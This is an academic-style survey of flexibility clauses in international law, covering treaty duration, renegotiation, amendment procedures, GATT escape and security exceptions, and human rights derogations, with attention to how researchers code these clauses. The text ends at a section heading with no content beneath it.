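*Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (Koremenos, 2016) argues that uncertainty is a major cause of broken promises, so an end date can make a commitment more credible. Suppose a quota unexpectedly costs a country 10 a year, and breaking it would bring a one-off penalty of 25. With two years left to run, the country would lose only 20 by complying, so it complies. If the quota were permanent, the country would do better to break it.

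Permanent agreements can also require very little. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements required a greater change in behaviour than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. She also doubts that the United States would have joined a permanent coffee cartel. The US government set aside its free-market principles for a time because it feared that unstable coffee prices would bring down Latin American economies during the Cold War. The cartel had no further purpose once prices had recovered, those economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Koremenos compares its end to a patient's last hospital visit after a broken limb has healed.

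A government that is serious about a treaty may ask for a short term, but so would one that merely wants an early way out, so a short term alone doesn't prove either weak or serious commitment. A term also may not bind a party for its full length. The timber agreement runs for ten years, but a member can leave on ninety days' notice. To judge commitment from duration, researchers also need to know how much the treaty demands and how easily a party can leave before the end.

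### What leads governments to renegotiate

States may never use a clause that permits renegotiation. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements*, studied actual changes to bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Many of these treaties let an investor take the host government to arbitration. Haftel and Thompson propose that governments learn what they have agreed to when investors bring claims against them, and that this leads them to renegotiate.

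They followed 2,043 treaties year by year, from entry into force until the parties revised them or until 2010. They found 177 renegotiations, of which about 60% were replacement treaties and the rest were signed amendments. Renegotiation occurred in only 0.6% of the treaty-years, so they checked their main results with a statistical method designed for rare events. Three methods gave similar results, which strongly supported the learning explanation after they controlled for other political and economic factors.

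Nearly all investment treaties have an initial term, usually ten years, after which a party can withdraw or seek new terms. Yet governments had renegotiated fewer than one in ten by 2010. About a quarter of the renegotiations took place in the first nine years, when most of the treaties were still in their initial term, so reaching the end of the term was neither necessary nor sufficient for renegotiation. A dataset that recorded only the duration clause would be almost no use for predicting which treaties would change.

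South Africa reconsidered its investment treaties after European investors brought an arbitration claim over its rules on black economic empowerment in the mining industry. The parties settled, so the government had not lost, but the case led it to examine how the treaties might affect its social policy. China, by contrast, began to sign treaties with stronger protection for investors and access to binding arbitration as its companies invested more abroad.

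It is harder to show that governments learned something than that they reacted to a painful case. A claim threatens a government with a large award and stirs up domestic opposition, and either could lead to renegotiation even if officials already understood the treaty. Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019) report in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* that governments have renegotiated or ended about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements, and that this is usually seen as a "backlash" to reclaim sovereignty. China's move towards stronger arbitration doesn't fit that view, but learning could explain it quite easily.

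In Koremenos's model, learning helps to preserve cooperation because the parties can correct the division of gains. If they can only stay or leave, learning may undermine cooperation instead. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one party, though neither knows which at the start. Each party stays while it thinks it is likely enough to be the favoured one, and the agreement ends if either leaves. Such agreements can last too long or end too soon. Vague terms slow learning and keep the agreement going, while precedents from earlier disputes can end it sooner by showing who is likely to win future ones. A renegotiation provision therefore seems most valuable where disputes will quickly reveal who has the better deal.

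### Amendment procedures and the states that refuse

A treaty amendment usually has to pass several stages, unlike a developer's change to its own safety framework. Bélanger and Morin studied these stages in 691 environmental agreements with three or more parties, signed between 1857 and 2015. They found that 335 of the agreements (48.5%) have amendment procedures, and some have more than one, for a total of 491 procedures. The figure of 847 in Université Laval's list is evidently not a count of agreements, because it equals these 491 procedures plus the 356 agreements without any.

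Bélanger and Morin coded adoption, entry into force and coverage for each amendment procedure. Adoption is the decision to approve the new wording, either by unanimity or consensus or by a majority. Entry into force may require acceptance by every party or by a set share of them, and some treaties count silence as acceptance after a deadline. Coverage is whether the amendment then binds only the states that accept it, all except those that object, or every party. Some treaties expel states that do not accept. Where a clause does not specify one of these points, the coders applied the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

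They found 52 different combinations and grouped them into four families.

| Family | How an amendment passes | What happens to a state that refuses | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Every party must consent before it takes effect | It blocks the amendment | About 33% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | All must agree to adopt it, but not all must ratify | It can block adoption, or stay under the old text | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
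| Soft Majority | A majority adopts it | It stays under the old text | Over 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | A majority adopts it and brings it into force | It must accept the new text or leave | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a Soft Majority procedure. If attempts at consensus fail, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the parties that accept it. The timber agreement has a Hard Majority procedure. Once enough members have accepted an amendment, the rest must accept it within ninety days or cease to be members. Sixteen of the Hard Majority procedures have no such automatic exit, so an amendment binds a state that objects unless it withdraws from the whole treaty. These sixteen mostly concern minor matters, and states had never amended the few treaties in which an important change could be imposed on a state that objected.

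States often use a looser procedure for annexes. Of the 491 procedures, 163 apply only to annexes, and 53% of these are Soft Majority. We calculate from the overall shares that about a third of the remaining procedures are Soft Majority. Parties can tolerate differences in their quotas or lists of substances more easily than differences in the rules on how the treaty's institutions work.

Treaties with an amendment procedure had 1.42 amendments on average, compared with 0.10 for those without one. Noémie Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, also reports statistical links between some built-in mechanisms and more frequent changes to environmental treaties. These clauses probably make amendment easier, but states also have more reason to include them when they expect frequent updates. The ease of the procedure can't be the whole explanation, because treaties with a Hard Veto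 had more amendments than those with a Soft Veto.

The membership figures complicate the Rational Design conjecture that flexibility falls as the number of parties grows. In this sample, larger treaties were more likely to have an amendment procedure, and their procedures were more likely to use majority voting. A veto that is tolerable among eight parties could stop nearly every change among forty. Large groups may therefore avoid frequent renegotiation and still make amendment easier. But Hard Veto procedures were more common when the United States or Russia was a party, perhaps because a powerful state has little to gain from a rule that lets others outvote it.

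Majority adoption makes change easier, but the parties may end up with different obligations. For example, states have added many chemicals to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, but when Bélanger and Morin wrote, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China eleven. The old text still governs relations between a state that refuses an amendment and every other party. A treaty with six parties has 15 pairs of states. If one party refuses an amendment that has passed, five pairs remain under the old terms. If two refuse, nine do, so a third of the members can keep most of the pairs under the old terms.

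## Escape clauses in trade and investment agreements

An escape clause, unlike an amendment, leaves the treaty's terms unchanged. Many such clauses are modeled on Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty in which governments promised not to raise tariffs above agreed levels. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the GATT's rules in 1995, and its members added an Agreement on Safeguards that governs how they use Article XIX. A safeguard is a temporary import restriction imposed under an escape clause.

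### Article XIX, part by part

Under the WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a government can invoke the escape clause only if a rise in imports results from "unforeseen developments" and from the government's own GATT commitments. The rise must also cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers of the same or a competing product.

In 1951 a working party of GATT members applied these conditions to a United States tariff increase on women's fur felt hats, after Czechoslovakia complained. The working party thought that a change in hat fashions was foreseeable, but that the American negotiators could not have expected it to affect competition so strongly. The figures on injury were inconclusive, so the working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt and concluded that Czechoslovakia had not shown an absence of serious injury. Someone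 coding only the treaty text would record a strict test, but this decision let a government pass it unless its claim was plainly unreasonable.

The text sets no time limit beyond "for such time as may be necessary". Australia began restricting car imports in the mid-1970s. In 1982 the European Community complained that the restrictions had hurt its producers for seven years and that Australia planned to continue them for three more.

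A government that uses Article XIX must notify the other members and consult the exporting countries, beforehand if it can, but it may go ahead without their consent if the talks fail. The exporting countries may then withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" from it, provided they act within ninety days and give thirty days' notice. The GATT members could disapprove of retaliation they considered excessive, but they never did. Article XIX does not mention compensation, but the importing country may agree during the talks to lower other tariffs so that the exporters will not retaliate.

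Each of these parts can become a variable on a code sheet.

| Part of the clause | Article XIX (1947) | Safeguards Agreement (1995) | What a coder could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unexpected rise in imports that threatens serious injury | Similar, with injury defined | Type of event, and whether it must be unforeseen |
| Required showing | No set procedure | Published investigation by a national authority | None, a stated reason, an investigation or outside approval |
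| Duration | As long as necessary | Four years, or eight with an extension | Maximum length, and whether a party can extend it |
| Repeat use | No rule | A wait, generally as long as the first measure lasted | Length of the wait |
| Compensation | Negotiable | Negotiable | None, negotiable or compulsory |
| Retaliation | Allowed on thirty days' notice | Usually barred for the first three years | Whether allowed, and how soon |

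UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, describes the Safeguards Agreement as the first to elaborate requirements that had stayed virtually unchanged since 1947. *Article XIX*, an Occidental College course guide, notes that the duty to hold a public investigation was new. Under Article 5 of the WTO's text of the agreement, a government that restricts imports by quota must normally let in at least the average imports of the last three representative years. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, written for American exporters, illustrates the rule on repeat use with a safeguard that lasted three years, after which the importing country must generally wait another three before it restricts the same product again.

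The bar on retaliation applies only if imports have risen in absolute terms, not merely as a share of the market, and the safeguard follows the agreement's other rules. The new agreement therefore reduced the risk of retaliation for a government that used the escape clause and could prove it met these conditions.

Even a detailed code sheet can force a coder to give one answer for a clause whose requirements change over time. The bilateral safeguard in the free trade agreement between the United States and Oman (International Trade Administration, 2023) requires an investigation and limits each measure to three years. Either country can act alone during the transition period, while the two are still phasing out their tariffs, but afterward it needs the other's consent. A "yes" or "no" code for whether the clause requires approval will be wrong for part of the agreement's life.

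### Rosendorff and Milner's model

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that a government must give something up when it uses an escape clause. Otherwise, its partners would have little reason to value a promise it can suspend whenever imports hurt a domestic industry. The paper was one of the eight studies in the original Rational Design issue.

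The model has two countries that trade one good, with one producer in each. In every period each government sets a tariff $t$ to maximise

$$W = CS(t) + \gamma\,\Pi(t,t^*) + tM(t).$$

Here $CS$ is the benefit to consumers, which falls as the tariff rises. $\Pi$ is the home firm's profit, which rises with the home tariff and falls with the foreign tariff $t^*$. The last term is tariff revenue. The weight $\gamma$ measures how much political pressure the firm can apply, and it changes unpredictably from one period to the next. A government knows the current pressure at home, but not the pressure abroad or in future periods.

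These preferences create a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does best if it alone protects its industry ($D$), next best if both keep tariffs low ($P$), worse if both protect ($N$) and worst if only the other protects ($S$). The gain from cheating, $B = D - P$, grows with the pressure at home. Suppose each government threatens to end cooperation forever if the other cheats. With $\delta$ as the discount factor, this deters cheating in every period only if

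$$\delta > \frac{\max B}{P - N + \max B}.$$

If cooperation is worth 2 more per period than mutual protection and the largest possible gain from cheating is 10, the discount factor $\delta$ must exceed 10/12, or about 0.83, for cooperation to last. Less patient governments will cooperate only until one of them faces a bad enough shock.

Rosendorff and Milner then add an option for a government under pressure to protect its industry for one period, incur a penalty $k$, and return to cooperation in the next. Its partner does not retaliate, partly because it may want to do the same later. The two governments bargain over the size of $k$ before any trade takes place.

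A simplified version, with plain numbers in place of tariffs and profits, shows why the price of escape, $k$, matters. Let the gain from protection, $g$, be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and let future cooperation be worth a fixed $V = 8$. (With the figures above, a discount factor of 0.8 gives $0.8/0.2 \times 2 = 8$.) A government gets 8 if it complies, $g$ if it breaches the agreement and loses future cooperation, and $g - k + 8$ if it uses the escape clause. It therefore prefers escape to compliance when $g$ exceeds $k$, and to breach when $k$ is below 8.

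| Price of escape | Complies | Escapes | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | 80% | – | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 9 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Without an escape clause, the government breaches whenever $g$ exceeds 8. This has a 20% chance of happening in each period, and a breach ends cooperation for good, so the agreement collapses in the fifth period on average. A clause with a price of 6 prevents the collapse, but the government suspends the agreement in 40% of periods. At a price of 1, the agreement never collapses but is rarely in operation. At 9, the price exceeds the value of future cooperation, so the government never uses the clause and breaches as often as it would without one.

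In this simplified version, the best price would be just under 8, since that prevents every breach with the fewest suspensions. In the paper itself, $V$ depends on the price. A low price makes the future less valuable because the partner will suspend its promise often, and a high price means the government gives up more each time it uses the escape clause itself. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments would choose the price that makes the agreement most valuable to both, unless a government would rather leave at that price. In that case, they choose the highest price at which it would stay.

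Impatient governments need an escape clause with a lower penalty for using it. If future cooperation were worth only 5, a government would breach in half of all periods with a penalty of 6, but would never breach with any penalty below 5. One of the paper's more surprising results is that governments that care too little about the future to keep a rigid agreement can still keep a flexible one.

The penalty for escaping, $k$, needs no outside enforcer, because a government accepts it voluntarily to keep its partner's cooperation. The institution only has to confirm that the government has accepted the penalty. In the paper's model, the escaping government loses $k$ but its partner receives nothing, whereas compensation under Article XIX goes to the injured exporters. Such a transfer would make a partner's escapes easier to tolerate, so the best penalty could differ from the one in the model.

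Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make the original bargain easier to reach, much as end dates do. They do not test the model statistically but offer some evidence that fits it. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, under which governments kept their currencies within fixed bands, became stricter about allowing devaluations as monetary union approached. Britain and Italy left the mechanism in 1992, which is broadly what the model predicts when escape becomes too difficult.

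Their evidence from arms control is weaker. They note that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed withdrawal but not temporary suspension, and suggest that domestic pressure on governments is less volatile over arms control. A simpler explanation is that a government can lower a tariff again after a crisis, but missiles built during a suspension still exist when it ends.

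### What governments did with Article XIX

Governments invoked Article XIX about 150 times from 1950 to 1994, according to figures Rosendorff and Milner take from the trade economists Bernard Hoekman and Michel Kostecki. (The accompanying yearly averages imply a total nearer 170, so the count is approximate.) Governments used antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at less than "fair value", far more often. *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown 2002) reports that they imposed over 700 antidumping measures from 1987 to 1994 and only 18 measures under Article XIX.

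American firms made similar choices. They can petition for a safeguard under Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, which puts the escape clause into US law. There were 92 such cases from 1975 to 1990, and 13 industries obtained relief. In the early 1980s, a single year saw about as many petitions for antidumping duties and duties against foreign subsidies as there were safeguard cases in that whole period.

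Antidumping is less burdensome for a government than Article XIX safeguards because a government that accuses the exporter of unfair trade owes no compensation. Some importing countries instead pressed exporters into "voluntary" export restraints, under which the exporters limited their sales and received the resulting higher prices. Both practices are consistent with the model, in which governments choose the least burdensome escape available. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, banned voluntary restraints and made safeguards less burdensome, partly to bring governments back to Article XIX.

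The history of compensation is harder to reconcile with the model. GATT officials counted 20 cases up to 1987 in which a government had agreed or offered to compensate. Ten were in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one after that. If having to compensate kept governments from using Article XIX too often, they should have used it much more once they stopped compensating. Instead, its use fell slightly, from 3.9 times a year up to 1984 to 3.2 times a year in the following decade.

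Some of the decline in compensation may have come from governments choosing different measures. They usually offered compensation when they raised a tariff, and tariff measures fell from 80% of Article XIX actions in the 1950s to 30% in the 1970s. If the number of actions per decade stayed about the same, this change alone would have cut compensation cases from ten to about four, but they fell to one. Tariff measures also recovered to about half of all actions in the 1980s, and compensation did not.

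Retaliation is a better defence of the model. The same GATT note reports that exporters invoked their right to retaliate more often as compensation became rarer. Importing governments therefore still risked a penalty, but the risk depended on who the exporter was. In 1984 the chairman of the GATT Council reported a general recognition that some countries could use retaliation more effectively than others. A government that restricted imports mainly from small countries may have faced almost no penalty.

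### Paying for escape and justifying it

In *Making and bending international rules*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks how treaty designers can allow flexibility without inviting abuse. He distinguishes between requiring a government to offer compensation for using an escape clause, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model, and requiring it to justify doing so by proving that exceptional circumstances exist. Pelc argues that trade law moved from compensation to justification.

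An escape clause can require a government to pay for escaping or to justify it. If the government has to pay, nobody needs to judge whether the emergency is real, because a government that merely finds its promise inconvenient will not pay. Payment also lets a government escape for any reason, including an election. If the clause requires justification instead, a government in real difficulty pays nothing, but somebody has to check its claim, and the clause covers only the reasons that the treaty lists.

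In the numerical example, suppose that the treaty allows escape only for import surges, and that a surge is the cause in half of the periods in which $g$ exceeds 6 and does not occur in any other period. If an impartial body checks every claim without error, the government escapes in 20% of periods, half as often as at a price of 6. But in 10% of periods $g$ exceeds 8 for some other reason, and the government breaches. Requiring justification therefore gives the partners more compliance from period to period, but the government still breaches when there is a large shock that the drafters did not list.

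The 1995 changes allow a rough test because they limited retaliation against safeguards but raised the standard of proof. If retaliation were the main deterrent, governments should have switched from antidumping to safeguards. Bown observes that many of the new rules made safeguards more attractive, yet governments still avoided them. The University of Turku's *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* attributes this partly to WTO rulings that struck down many safeguards and partly to the less rigorous requirements for antidumping. This supports Pelc's emphasis on proof, although under either account governments would have kept using antidumping as long as it was easier.

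Proof also matters less if the penalty for breaking the rules is small. WTO remedies require a member to change its future conduct but not to repair past harm (Vidigal 2025, *Not So Member-Driven After All*). In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs on steel. It lost the final appeal in November 2003 and removed the tariffs the following month, but owed nothing for the 20 months of unlawful protection. In the model a breach ends all cooperation, whereas here it led to a lost case and a threat of retaliation.

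### Escape clauses outside trade

COIL's 19% figure for escape clauses would probably be higher if its sample had a separate heading for trade, where these clauses are most common. The sample does include human rights treaties, some of which allow derogation.

The Rational Design conjecture predicts escape clauses where governments are most uncertain about the state of the world. Rosendorff and Milner narrow this to uncertainty about domestic pressure, which COIL's coders do not record separately. A fishing agreement could score high on uncertainty because nobody knows the size of the fish stock, and a currency agreement could score just as high because voters may not tolerate a recession. Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts an escape clause mainly for the currency agreement.

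Koremenos sees the approval requirement in some escape clauses as a safeguard against opportunism. She disagrees with scholars who think flexibility clauses soften a treaty, and argues that details such as approval allow a treaty to be flexible without weakening it. If so, states should require approval mainly where a party could gain a lot by inventing an emergency and the others could not easily tell. Where an emergency is obvious, as after an earthquake, approval would only cause delay.

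The small number of cases limits any test of this. Of COIL's 234 agreements, 19% is about 44. If half of those required approval, the margin of error on that share would be about 15 percentage points either way, even before dividing the agreements by subject or cooperation problem. COIL is probably large enough to show a strong pattern in approval requirements but not a moderate one.

### Do escape clauses lead to deeper commitments?

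Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, test whether states commit to more when they can escape their commitments. They study antidumping, which they call the WTO's chief flexibility provision. The treaty gives every member the same right to use it, so coding the text would show no differences between members. But a government can use that right only if its own law provides for antidumping investigations, so Kucik and Reinhardt compare states that have such a law with states without one.

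Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) find that states with an antidumping mechanism are significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs, and to charge lower tariffs in practice. The last result matters because a government could accept a strict limit and then use antidumping duties to get around it.

A simple comparison of the two groups would not show that flexibility caused the difference. Suppose that 100 governments favour free trade and charge tariffs of 10%, while 100 others are reluctant and charge 30%. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second have antidumping laws, the average tariff is 14% with a law and 26% without, even if the laws have no effect. Causation can also run the other way, and Kucik and Reinhardt find that joining the WTO makes a state more likely to adopt an antidumping mechanism.

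Only members make WTO tariff commitments, which creates another problem for the comparison. If an antidumping law persuades reluctant governments to join, the members with such laws will include many reluctant ones, and comparing only members will make the laws look less useful than they are. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore model which states have a mechanism and which states join, as well as what they then promise. Such corrections usually depend on a variable that affects whether a state has the law but has no other effect on its tariffs, and these are hard to find in trade policy. The study is still much better evidence than a raw correlation, and it supports the claim that flexibility and deeper commitments go together.

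Evidence on who uses antidumping helps explain why it would work as insurance. Bown (2008), in *The WTO and Antidumping in Developing Countries*, matched antidumping cases with production data for 28 industries in nine developing countries and found that the industries that sought and received protection were responding to macroeconomic shocks. Rosendorff and Milner have this kind of pressure in mind, but the antidumping rules are meant to address unfair pricing by foreign firms, and a recession at home is not evidence of that. A coder who recorded only the official trigger would miss antidumping's use as a general escape clause.

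### Exceptions that a state judges for itself

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or arms traffic, or if the member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" make the exception at least partly self-judging, because they leave the decision to the state that relies on it. This exception would score close to zero throughout on the code sheet for Article XIX, because it requires no investigation, time limit or compensation.

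In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments would constantly use an exception that carried no penalty. Yet for decades they hardly used the security exception, perhaps because each feared what others would do with it. Sweden tested its limits in 1975 by restricting footwear imports on the grounds that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden lifted most of the restrictions within two years. Pinchis-Paulsen searched American archives to establish what the US drafters meant by the exception's wording and its place in the treaty. At the 1947 negotiations, a US delegate acknowledged the difficulty of leaving room for real security measures without letting countries pass off commercial ones as security.

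A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision, and the United States supported this view. The panel disagreed. It held that a panel can decide whether a war or emergency exists, and that the state must explain its security interests in good faith and show that its measures could plausibly protect them. Russia met this test and won. The ruling moved Article XXI some way towards requiring states to justify their measures, though with a low standard of proof.

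The United States was less successful in defending the tariffs it imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018, citing national security. In December 2022, WTO panels found that the global excess steel capacity it cited was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the findings and appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it, so the rulings have no binding force.

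Several trading partners had already treated these tariffs as disguised safeguards, which would have given them a right to retaliate. In 2023 a panel ruled that China could not treat them this way, because the United States had never invoked Article XIX. Partners' right to retaliate can therefore depend on which label a government chooses. In 2025 India also argued that American metal tariffs were safeguards, and the United States again replied that they were security measures.

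Investment treaties raise the same question of who judges whether an exception applies. During its financial crisis of 2001–02, Argentina froze utility prices and ended their link to the dollar, and foreign investors brought dozens of claims. The investment treaty between Argentina and the United States permits measures "necessary" for public order or essential security, without the words "which it considers". In 2005 one tribunal rejected Argentina's defence and ordered it to pay the American company CMS about $133 million. In 2006 another tribunal, ruling on LG&E's claim over the same crisis, excused Argentina for about 17 months but held it liable for what it did before and after.

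The LG&E tribunal treated the exception much like an escape clause, granting relief only while the emergency lasted. The legal scholar Alan Sykes has argued for this approach, and Alvarez Jimenez, in *Advancing Doctrine through Devil's Advocacy*, notes that the WTO's provisions on safeguards and balance-of-payments crises support it. The clause set no time limit, so a coder would have found nothing in the text to show that relief was temporary.

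The United States has since added "that it considers necessary" to the security exceptions in its model investment treaty. A footnote in its trade agreement with Peru requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. A yes-or-no variable for security exceptions would give the Argentine and Peruvian texts the same value. A more useful variable would record whether the text lets a tribunal decide if the measure was necessary, lets it review only some of the conditions, or rules out review.

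## Derogations from human rights treaties

When a government suspends obligations under a human rights treaty, it mostly hurts people in its own country. The other parties lose little, whereas suspending a trade promise hurts foreign exporters, whose government can demand compensation. Derogation clauses therefore require a state to justify the suspension rather than compensate the other parties. They also leave less to the state's own judgement than the GATT's security exception does.

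### What the clauses require

The main examples of derogation clauses are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The United Kingdom proposed the ICCPR's clause in 1947. It argued that war already loosened a state's treaty obligations unless the treaty provided otherwise, so a derogation clause would restrict what governments could do in wartime (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss 2011, *Emergency and Escape*). The United States and the Netherlands preferred general limits on rights, while France wanted the clause to cover crises short of war (Comstock 2026, *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*). In 1952 the negotiators agreed that the clause would cover any emergency that threatens "the life of the nation".

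| Element | ICCPR, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Necessity | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same |
| Other limits | No conflict with other international obligations, and no discrimination solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion | No conflict with other international obligations |
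| Rights that a state may never suspend | Life; freedom from torture, slavery, imprisonment for breach of contract and retroactive criminal law; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment |
| Notice | To the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, with the provisions suspended and the reasons, and again when the suspension ends | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, with the measures and the reasons, and again when they end |
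| Review | The Human Rights Committee, through state reports and some individual complaints | The European Court of Human Rights, through binding judgments |

The European Court has been fairly deferential to governments about whether an emergency exists. In a 1978 case between Ireland and the United Kingdom, it held that national authorities are generally better placed than an international judge to decide whether there is one. In 2001 it upheld a detention under a British derogation filed ten years earlier. The Court examines more closely whether the measures taken are necessary and whether they discriminate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The Court ruled against the United Kingdom in 2009 because the power did not apply to British citizens who posed the same threat.

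Article 4 also lists fewer non-derogable rights than the Human Rights Committee applies. The CCPR Centre's *Non-derogable rights under the ICCPR* adds, among other things, a victim's right to an effective remedy and a detainee's right to humane treatment.

Some human rights treaties have no derogation clause. The Convention against Torture rules out any emergency as a justification for torture. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does not mention derogation, and Fellmeth (2023) reports that the African Commission interprets this omission as a ban that applied even during Chad's civil war. Treaties that explicitly ban derogation therefore need a different code from treaties that do not mention it, where the effect of the omission is disputed.

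### Turning notices into data

Derogation notices are public and dated, so researchers can study how states use derogation clauses as well as how negotiators wrote them. Hafner-Burton and colleagues coded notices under the ICCPR and the European and American conventions up to the end of 2008. For each country and year, they recorded whether any derogation was in force. They also recorded what share of the notices named the suspended rights, what share gave an expected duration, and how many years the derogation lasted. They found American Convention notices only from 2001 onward, so the data probably miss some earlier Latin American cases.

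The dataset contains 586 derogations by 33 states, spread over 232 country-years. Peru accounts for 45% of the derogations but only 9% of the country-years, because its constitution limits a state of emergency to sixty days and each extension leads to another notice. Israel has had a single derogation in force since 1991, which appears in the data as 17 derogations, one for each year to 2007. Peru therefore has about 16 times as many derogations as Israel, but only 21 country-years to Israel's 17. The main statistical tests sensibly use country-years.

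Counting years treats a narrow derogation like a broad one. In August 1990 Turkey suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces. It lifted the restrictions in some provinces in early 1991, and in May 1992 it restored all but one of the rights in the others. Turkey scores 1 in each of those years, so a coder would need separate variables for the rights suspended and the territory covered to record the change.

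The duration variable needs care too. Article 4 of the ICCPR requires only a second notice once the suspension is over, though Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe the treaty as requiring a state to give an end date for its measures. The American Convention does require an end date in the first notice, as Helfer (2021) points out in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*. Omitting the date can therefore breach the American Convention but not the ICCPR.

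### Emergencies without a notice

Many governments declare an emergency without filing a notice of derogation. They may not have restricted any rights, they may have suspended rights without reporting it, or they may have restricted rights only in ways the treaty always allows. For example, the ICCPR lets a government limit public assemblies to protect public health, and the Human Rights Committee tells states not to derogate from the right of assembly if such limits are enough.

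| Emergency declared | Notice filed | What the government may be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suspending rights openly, though perhaps more than the treaty allows |
| Yes | No | Suspending nothing, restricting rights within ordinary limits, or suspending rights unlawfully |
| No, despite a crisis | No | The same, except that the ICCPR permits no derogation until the government proclaims an emergency |

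If researchers group all cases without a derogation notice, a peaceful country that respects rights gets the same score as one that jails its critics under an emergency decree. They need to code the emergency, the notice and the restrictions separately.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues had coders search the US State Department's annual human rights reports for declared and undeclared emergencies. When a report mentioned none, the coders consulted at least three other sources. They found emergencies in 1,193 of the 3,555 country-years from 1977 to 2007 in which a state could have used one of the three clauses. States derogated in about a fifth of those 1,193. Every derogation followed a declared emergency, so the share would be higher if the count excluded undeclared ones.

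### Which states derogate

Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that derogating helps a government at home. By filing a notice, the government tells voters, judges and campaigners that its restrictions are necessary, temporary and lawful, and in return they give it some time before they challenge it. They can also hold the government to what it said in the notice. A government that nobody can vote out or take to court gains little from this, so it has less reason to file.

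The statistics broadly fit the argument. Among country-years with an emergency, the odds of derogating were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies and about twice as high for states whose courts could rule on executive actions. The coefficients are 0.927 and 0.683, and the one for courts is only just significant at the 5% level. The number of human rights treaties a state had ratified made no detectable difference, and neither did its aid from or trade with the United States and the European Union. This makes foreign audiences a less likely explanation.

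A second model compares four combinations of regime and court. Suppose that a stable democracy with a strong court has a 30% chance of derogating in an emergency year. The model then implies these chances for otherwise similar states:

| | Strong court | Weak court |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 30% | 6% |
| Other regime | 16% | 10% |

The difference between the two figures for weak courts is not statistically reliable, but there is no sign here that democracy without a strong court makes a state more likely to derogate. The combination of democracy and a strong court is what stands out. "Strong" is a generous label, because the variable records only whether such a court exists, not whether it ever rules against the government.

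Stable democracies gave more information in their derogation notices. Their notices were about 10 percentage points more likely to name the suspended rights and 7 points more likely to give a duration. Having a court that could review the executive made a state's notices 30 points more likely to give a duration, but made no clear difference to whether they named the rights. On average, 89% of notices named the rights and 86% gave a duration, so most notices from all kinds of state included this information.

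The evidence on duration fits the theory less well. If a derogation reassures voters because it is temporary, stable democracies with strong courts shouldn't derogate year after year. Yet neither democracy nor courts reliably predicted how long a derogation lasted, and five such states (Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom) derogated for five or more consecutive years. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that these states faced severe violence, often from foreigners or in border regions, and that voters and judges are more patient in such cases. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and concede that it doesn't explain every case.

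The study also measures which states file notices, but not whether the notices persuade people at home. When the British government derogated in 2001, the home secretary said publicly that his head would be on the block if he got it wrong, which is the kind of signal the theory describes. Three years later Britain's highest court ruled against the detention power anyway. Some states may file notices simply as a legal routine. A Dominican law on emergencies requires the government to derogate, and states that have derogated once are much more likely to do so again. Routine and signalling could both explain the notices, and the data can't clearly separate them.

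Under either explanation, frequent derogation is poor evidence of weak commitment. In a hypothetical case, 100 governments that take the treaty seriously and 100 that don't all face emergencies. Of the serious governments, 40 suspend rights and all 40 file notices. Of the others, 80 suspend rights but only 4 file. A researcher who counted notices would conclude that the serious governments were ten times as ready to abandon their promises, although they suspended rights half as often. Democracies also file more reservations when they join human rights treaties, and counting those can mislead in the same way.

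### Whether violations rise

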